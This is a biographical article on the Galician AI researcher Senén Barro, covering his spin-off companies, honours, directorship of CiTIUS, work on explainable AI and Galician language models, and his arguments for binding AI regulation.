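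Ramos Soto's doctoral thesis, which Barro and Bugarín supervised, examined fuzzy sets in programs that turn data into text. It won the 2016 thesis prize of the European Society for Fuzzy Logic and Technology and, in 2017, a national award for young computing researchers. In 2016 the university registered a related program, MonitorSI-Text, which it licensed to the company Ozona. Four more programs that Barro co-wrote went to another company, IMAXDI. Three have "BEATLAB" in their names, and the fourth, SERVANDOSaO2, appears from its title to deal with oxygen in the blood, so the group's old interest in monitoring patients had probably found a commercial use.

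### Two companies

Barro had spent years encouraging other academics to start businesses, and in 2012 he helped found a Spanish association of scientific entrepreneurs. Two companies came out of research at his centre. The figures below for their staff, investment and markets come from his own CV of July 2025.

Situm Technologies, founded in 2014, grew out of work on mobile robots. GPS signals do not reach far into buildings, so an indoor robot has to work out its position from its own sensors. A visitor using a phone to find their way around a large hospital has much the same problem. Situm sells a software kit that lets developers add indoor positioning to their apps and requires little equipment to be installed in the building. During the pandemic, the company adapted the technology to warn employees when a room was too crowded for safe distancing.

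Situm has more than 40 employees and has raised over €3 million from investors including the investment arms of the security company Prosegur and the travel technology company Amadeus. It sells in more than 20 countries and earns 70% of its revenue abroad, mainly in Japan, the United States and the Middle East. Its biggest users are airports, shopping centres and hospitals. In 2018, four years after the company was founded, the market research firm Gartner included Situm in its first comparison of indoor location services.

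Barro's role in Situm is less clear than the company's origin. In his CV, he describes it as a spin-off of the university but does not call himself a founder, though he does for the second company. Fundación BBVA's description, in Spanish, could mean that Situm is a spin-off of his or of his group.

He co-founded InVerbis Analytics in December 2020. The company combines two of the group's lines of research, process mining and text generation. Process mining reconstructs how an organisation really works from its computer records, each of which has a case number, an action and a time. A program can analyse thousands of these records and find, for instance, that an insurer's claims usually take five days but that those sent back for a missing signature take twenty. Most managers would struggle to read the diagrams that process mining produces, so InVerbis adds written explanations.

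Barro led a project to bring laboratory research to market, for which the Galician innovation agency provided €361,217 between January 2019 and September 2020. The company then raised more than €1 million in its first year and had passed €1.5 million by 2025. Barro says it ranks in the top ten of its category on Gartner Peer Insights, a site where customers review software.

The CV gives investment figures for both companies but no profit figures. The investment shows that investors believed in the technology. The spread of Situm's customers is better evidence that its product works.

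### Publications and honours

The University of Santiago de Compostela lists 280 publications by Barro, including magazine essays, an interview and a few duplicates. Barro claims more than 300 scientific papers, over 80 of them in international journals. He has supervised 17 doctoral theses. In July 2025, Google Scholar listed 10,752 citations of his work and an h-index of 41, which means that 41 of his works had at least 41 citations each. A single highly cited paper, such as the one on classifiers, can add thousands of citations to the total but raise the h-index by at most one, so the h-index is the better sign of a sustained record.

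His honours, as CiTIUS publishes them in the CV, are as follows.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Doctor José Tola Pasquel Medal | CINDA, the university group |
| 2007 | Honorary doctorate | Universidad San Luis Gonzaga de Ica, Peru |
| 2009 | Lotfi Zadeh medal | European Center for Soft Computing |
| 2010 | Galician excellence award, sciences and medicine | Association of Galician businesspeople in Catalonia |
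| 2012 | Corresponding academic, representing Galicia | Reial Acadèmia de Doctors |
| 2015 | Fellow | Royal Academy of Sciences of Galicia |
| 2020 | José García Santesmases national computing prize | Scientific Computer Society of Spain (SCIE) and Fundación BBVA |
| 2021 | Best paper award, with three co-authors | IDSTA, a conference on data science |
| 2024 | Best paper award for applications, with co-authors | EPIA, a Portuguese conference on AI |
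| 2024 | Galician of the Year in Science | Grupo Prensa Ibérica, a newspaper publisher |

The two academies gave him different kinds of membership. A corresponding academic usually represents an academy in another region, which fits the reference to Galicia in his 2012 title. He has been a fellow of the Galician academy since October 2015.

The first two awards came from the university sector while Barro was rector, and may owe as much to the office as to his research. The 2020 prize carries more weight because it came from the computing profession in Spain. Its jury rewarded his whole career rather than one discovery. CiTIUS's announcement, *Senén Barro, winner of the SCIE*, quotes the jury's praise for his "high quality contributions" to AI research and to knowledge transfer. The jury also mentioned the research group and technology startups he had founded, his promotion of entrepreneurship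 and public understanding of science, and his support for computing degrees in the posts he had held. The prize is named after José Mira's thesis supervisor.

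## Director of CiTIUS and public commentator on AI, 2019–2026

Barro had been scientific director of CiTIUS for about a year when he won the national computing prize in 2020. Someone else had run the centre for most of the ten years it had existed.

### Who founded CiTIUS

CiTIUS grew out of a "strategic grouping" of Santiago researchers, one of eight that the regional government recognised. The university's Governing Council approved the centre's regulations in May 2010, in the last weeks of Barro's rectorship. According to CiTIUS, it started with 32 researchers, whom an outside board had assessed. Its first head was Paulo Félix, one of the two colleagues Barro later named in his prize speech.

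Barro is a founder of CiTIUS only in a loose sense. He was rector when the university adopted the model of the singular centres and created CiTIUS, and he says in his CV that he supervised the research training of one in three of its principal investigators. But Félix got the centre going and directed it until 2019. In his introduction to the activity report for 2019–2021, Barro attributed the centre's results to good work from the beginning and thanked Félix.

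### From information to intelligent technologies

In 2019 the university rewrote the centre's regulations and divided its management between a scientific director and a deputy. Barro became scientific director in July, with Félix as deputy. Paula López Martínez replaced Félix in April 2020 and was still deputy in the summer of 2026.

The centre also changed its name in 2019, from a centre for information technologies to one for intelligent technologies, and kept the same initials. The turn towards AI seems to have begun under Félix, although Barro has described it as a decision made when he himself took over. In 2018 CiTIUS replaced its research programmes with eight new ones built around intelligent technologies, including machine learning, computer vision and personal robots. Its governing committee approved the new name in April 2019, three months before Barro's appointment. Barro may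 well have had a say in these changes as a senior researcher.

Under Barro, the centre's plan for 2020–2023 had two main aims: to specialise in intelligent technologies and to come closer to the standards of the leading international centres. The plan for 2024–2027 puts more weight on European projects and on recruiting researchers from abroad. The centre now has nine programmes, including one on trustworthy AI and another on virtual reality. Its work on virtual reality grew in 2021, when David Glowacki arrived with a European Research Council grant to use the technology to design nanomaterials.

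CiTIUS's *Memoria de Actividades 2024* records that four members of one research group asked to leave in January 2024, mainly because their work lay outside intelligent technologies, the centre's specialism. One of them had sat on the committee that advises Barro. It is hard to tell from outside which work counts as intelligent technologies, because the centre's largest new international project that year, RePowerSiC, concerns silicon carbide devices for sending power by laser in space.

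| | End of 2021 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attached researchers, assessed by the outside committee | 31 | 30 |
| All researchers | more than 120 | more than 160 |
| Collaborating researchers | 8 | 21 |
| Staff without doctorates hired for projects | 6 | 29 |
| Doctoral theses under way | 64 | 73 |
| Theses by foreign students | 20 | 23 |

The centre grew by about a third in three years, but its core did not grow. Most of the increase came from staff hired for particular projects and from collaborating researchers. Some of the growth reflects a change in who was counted, because CiTIUS created the category of collaborating researcher in 2021, partly to recognise people who already worked there regularly.

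In 2024 the centre took in €7.3 million and spent €4.9 million. About 74% of the income came from competitive public grants won by its researchers, 16% from the university and the regional government's programme for research centres, and 10% from contracts and agreements. Grants often arrive before the work they pay for, which probably explains much of the gap between income and spending. CiTIUS also reports raising €8.6 million that year, but this figure is not comparable with a single year's income because it includes €2.6 million of basic funding that has to last until 2027.

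Also in 2024, after a report by an outside committee, the regional government rated CiTIUS "A", the same rating that other singular centres in Santiago received. CiTIUS's *Organization* shows that its advisory board has since grown to eight members. Barro has some influence over his own supervision, because he and López hold two of the eight seats on the governing committee, which approves the plan and the budget and can propose the director's dismissal.

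### Explaining AI decisions in words

From October 2019 to September 2023, Barro coordinated NL4XAI, a European network for training researchers in explainable AI. It had a budget of €2.8 million, about €500,000 of it for CiTIUS. The partners included the Spanish technology company Indra and universities in Scotland, the Netherlands, Malta and Poland.

NL4XAI dealt with the old difficulty of explaining a neural network's results. A neural network that refuses someone a bank loan, for example, contains only thousands of numbers, which mean nothing to the applicant. A second program can change the applicant's details one at a time to find what would change the decision. It might find that an extra €200 of monthly income would have been enough. A language program then has to select which of many such findings to report and put them into a sentence. GALiWeather, the group's weather program, had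 to make the same kind of selection. NL4XAI also aimed to make explanations interactive, so that the applicant could ask, for example, about a smaller loan.

A fluent explanation can be wrong. The sentence about the €200 may be true of this applicant and still hide the great weight the program gives to a postcode. Good wording makes even an incomplete explanation more convincing, so researchers have to test separately whether people understand an explanation and whether it matches what the program did.

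Barro also argues that if the law requires a medical diagnosis system to explain its answers, somebody has to do the research that makes opaque neural networks more transparent. In 2024 he and four colleagues, including Luca Nannini, then a doctoral researcher at CiTIUS, published an article on putting explainable AI into practice under European Union rules.

### Language models for Galician

CiTIUS runs Proxecto Nós jointly with the Instituto da Lingua Galega, the university's institute for the Galician language. The project is meant to supply the language resources and technology that Galician lacks. A speech recogniser, for example, needs many hours of transcribed speech, and a language model learns to continue a text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Galician has far less of both than English, and a company that sells worldwide has little commercial reason to fill the gap.

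CiTIUS was already hiring for Nós in 2021. The main funding came later through ILENIA, a €7.5 million national programme for Spain's languages. Santiago received €2 million of this for 2023 to 2025, with Barro as its principal investigator. He led the university's €1.4 million project within ALIA, the Spanish government's plan for public language models, from July 2025 to June 2026.

One result was a generative model for Galician and Portuguese. The paper about it won an award at the Portuguese AI conference in 2024. The two languages are closely related, so a model can learn much from Portuguese that is also useful in Galician, but it may then write Galician with Portuguese words and spellings.

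CiTIUS calls Nós the most important language-technology project ever undertaken for Galician. That is probably true, though its funding is tiny compared with what the largest AI companies spend on a model. The text and speech collections may outlast the models, because other developers can use them too. The collections also have to be lawful, which Barro says is one of the project's main concerns. He says its researchers work closely on this with legal scholars in Santiago and Valencia.

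In November 2025 Barro spoke at the institute's symposium on AI and Galician. In his abstract, *A intelixencia artificial tomou a palabra* (Barro Ameneiro, 2025), he says that AI handles language fluently and coherently, and even with "certain doses of creativity". The talk also covered the cultural implications.

His work on language had already brought the 2017 conference on natural language generation to Santiago. He then chaired the organising committee of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2020 and 2024. The pandemic forced the 2020 conference online, which was presumably one reason Santiago was chosen again so soon. The 2024 conference took place in the city and brought in about €190,000 in sponsorship.

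### The case for binding law

By his own count, Barro wrote more than 450 articles for the press, social media and other general audiences in the ten years to July 2025, or nearly one a week. Some of his public work is practical, such as *Unha estratexia en IA para a empresa galega* (2021), on an AI strategy for Galician companies, which he and his colleague Luis Otero directed for the Foro Económico de Galicia.

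Two years later, in *Intelixencia artificial* (Barro Ameneiro, 2023), Barro asked whether AI was the electricity of the 21st century. He recalled the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which cut some companies' costs but produced more expectations than results. He had built such systems himself, and that experience may have made him wary of grand predictions.

He sets out his views on AI and the law at length in *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* (Barro Ameneiro, 2025), which grew out of a talk to legal philosophers in March 2024. He mainly argues that AI needs clear legal limits, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties according to how risky each use is. He calls such limits indispensable if AI is to benefit as many people as possible. He says that many colleagues disagree and that he speaks only for himself.

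Barro first argues that voluntary ethics are not enough. Many companies have set up ethics committees and paid for reports and conferences, often, in his view, to look responsible. He cites Google, which created an AI ethics committee and soon abolished it. He concludes that anything society considers essential should be compulsory.

He then responds to the common complaint that regulation is the worst thing for innovation, citing an essay by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone. He thinks uncertainty about the rules does more damage, because a company cannot plan around a limit it does not know. He concedes that the limits should also be wide, and that the details of the AI Act may still stifle innovation. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, because a clear rule can still be a bad one, and a small company may find compliance costs harder to bear than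 uncertainty.

Barro also wants the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because technology changes too fast. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and a recent Nvidia chip has 200 billion, about 87 million times as many. He admits that even researchers like himself failed to foresee the boom in language models. A law written around one technique would soon be out of date, but a rule about using AI for medical diagnosis would also cover later techniques.

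This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The same model can write a poem, screen job applicants and help an attacker find a weakness in a computer network, so its developer can't know all its uses in advance. The AI Act departs from the principle for these models by placing some duties directly on their developers.

Barro also thinks national laws need to be consistent, because large differences make AI harder to develop responsibly and rules easier to evade. He wants international agreements on autonomous weapons, the manipulation of behaviour and fake news, and points to the ban on biological weapons and the Paris climate agreement as precedents. He rejects the saying that the United States innovates, China copies and Europe regulates, citing the 181 federal bills on AI that American lawmakers proposed in 2023, up from 88 a year earlier. But these were only proposals, so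 they show interest in regulating AI more than actual regulation.

### Liability and privacy

Barro argues that AI needs reasonable guarantees, like those required of medicines before they reach patients. His main example is self-driving cars. When an obstacle appears suddenly, a human driver reacts by reflex, but a self-driving car can calculate in milliseconds, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should respond. Barro does not want each manufacturer to decide this by its own criteria.

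A car that keeps learning after it is sold raises a further problem. It could gradually learn, from a year of its owner's journeys, to brake too late. Barro asks who would be responsible, given that the manufacturer sold a safe car and the owner only drove it, but he does not answer. The question is relevant to his own research, because his group's papers on continual federated learning deal with models that keep changing after their release.

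He says less about surveillance, though he mentions that facial recognition threatens privacy and consent, and praises the European Union for acting early on data protection. His research on federated learning offers a partial technical remedy. The method leaves people's data on their own devices, but the model updates that the devices send back can sometimes reveal that data. Barro, José Miguel Burés and Roberto Iglesias wrote the chapter on federated learning in Funcas' *Ingeniería de la IA responsable* (2026).

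### Education and jobs

In 2022 the University of Santiago began teaching a degree in AI. Its course on the legal side of AI is worth three credits, which Barro considers too few. It bothers him more that the course is optional, because he thinks every AI specialist should learn that the law applies to their decisions. He also wants all law students to know enough about AI to interpret the rules on it, and he wants short courses for practising lawyers.

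He extends this to everyone else, arguing that people who do not know their rights cannot defend them and that a misinformed society is "a condemned society". He also co-wrote a 2023 review of research on AI literacy in schools, meaning the knowledge pupils need to understand AI and use it well.

Barro is vaguer about jobs. He expects machines to take over more and more tasks that only people used to do, and says that society should rethink how it measures productivity and distributes employment. He does not say how it should do so or how many jobs he expects to disappear.

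### Large companies and fears of superintelligence

Barro criticizes large technology companies most sharply, especially American ones. He writes that they control today's markets and, because they also lead the research, decide what AI will become. He describes their goals as "not exactly the common good". He wants the law to limit monopolies and protect intellectual property, though he doubts that regulation alone can reverse their dominance.

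CiTIUS has close ties to business. Its scientific director appoints an advisory council of business and social figures, which includes Microsoft's national technology officer in Spain and the head of Plexus Tech. From September 2024, Barro led a €1.2 million university chair in AI for precision medicine that is named after Plexus Tech. These ties show how hard it is for a centre that has to raise most of its own money to keep its distance from business, though they don't contradict his argument, since the council only advises and most of the companies are Spanish.

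Barro is equally impatient with self-appointed "gurus" who always predict that a superintelligence will annihilate humanity and those who expect AI to cure everything, including death. He wants real experts to answer both in simple but rigorous language. In this article, however, he dismisses the fear of annihilation without arguing against it, and some leading researchers share that fear. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

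Barro takes some speculative ideas seriously. He believes there is a real possibility that AI systems will one day have some kind of consciousness. He says it is too early to regulate this, but that lawyers should begin to think about it. The same reasoning could apply to superintelligence.

### Posts held in 2026

Barro was still scientific director of CiTIUS in the autumn of 2026. Rede de Centros Singulares da USC's *Ciencia Singular* names him in that post on its page for the open day of 24 October. So does Código Cero's *Senén Barro falará hoxe en Pontedeume de IA* (2026), which announced his 15 October talk in the Galician town of Pontedeume on AI tools that are here to stay and how to use them.

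That summer he had hosted the head of Spain's state research agency at the centre. According to CiTIUS, he told the visitors that Galicia was becoming more attractive for science, and López presented energHius, a new spin-off based on more than ten years of work in microelectronics.

He remains a full professor and a fellow of the Galician academy of sciences. He also belongs to the Scientific Council of the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank. According to CiTIUS's *Senén Barro joins the Elcano Royal Institute's Scientific Council*, the council is a consultative body meant to strengthen the institute's analysis and its influence on universities and society. Spanish professors can stay in their posts until 70, which Barro will reach in November 2032.
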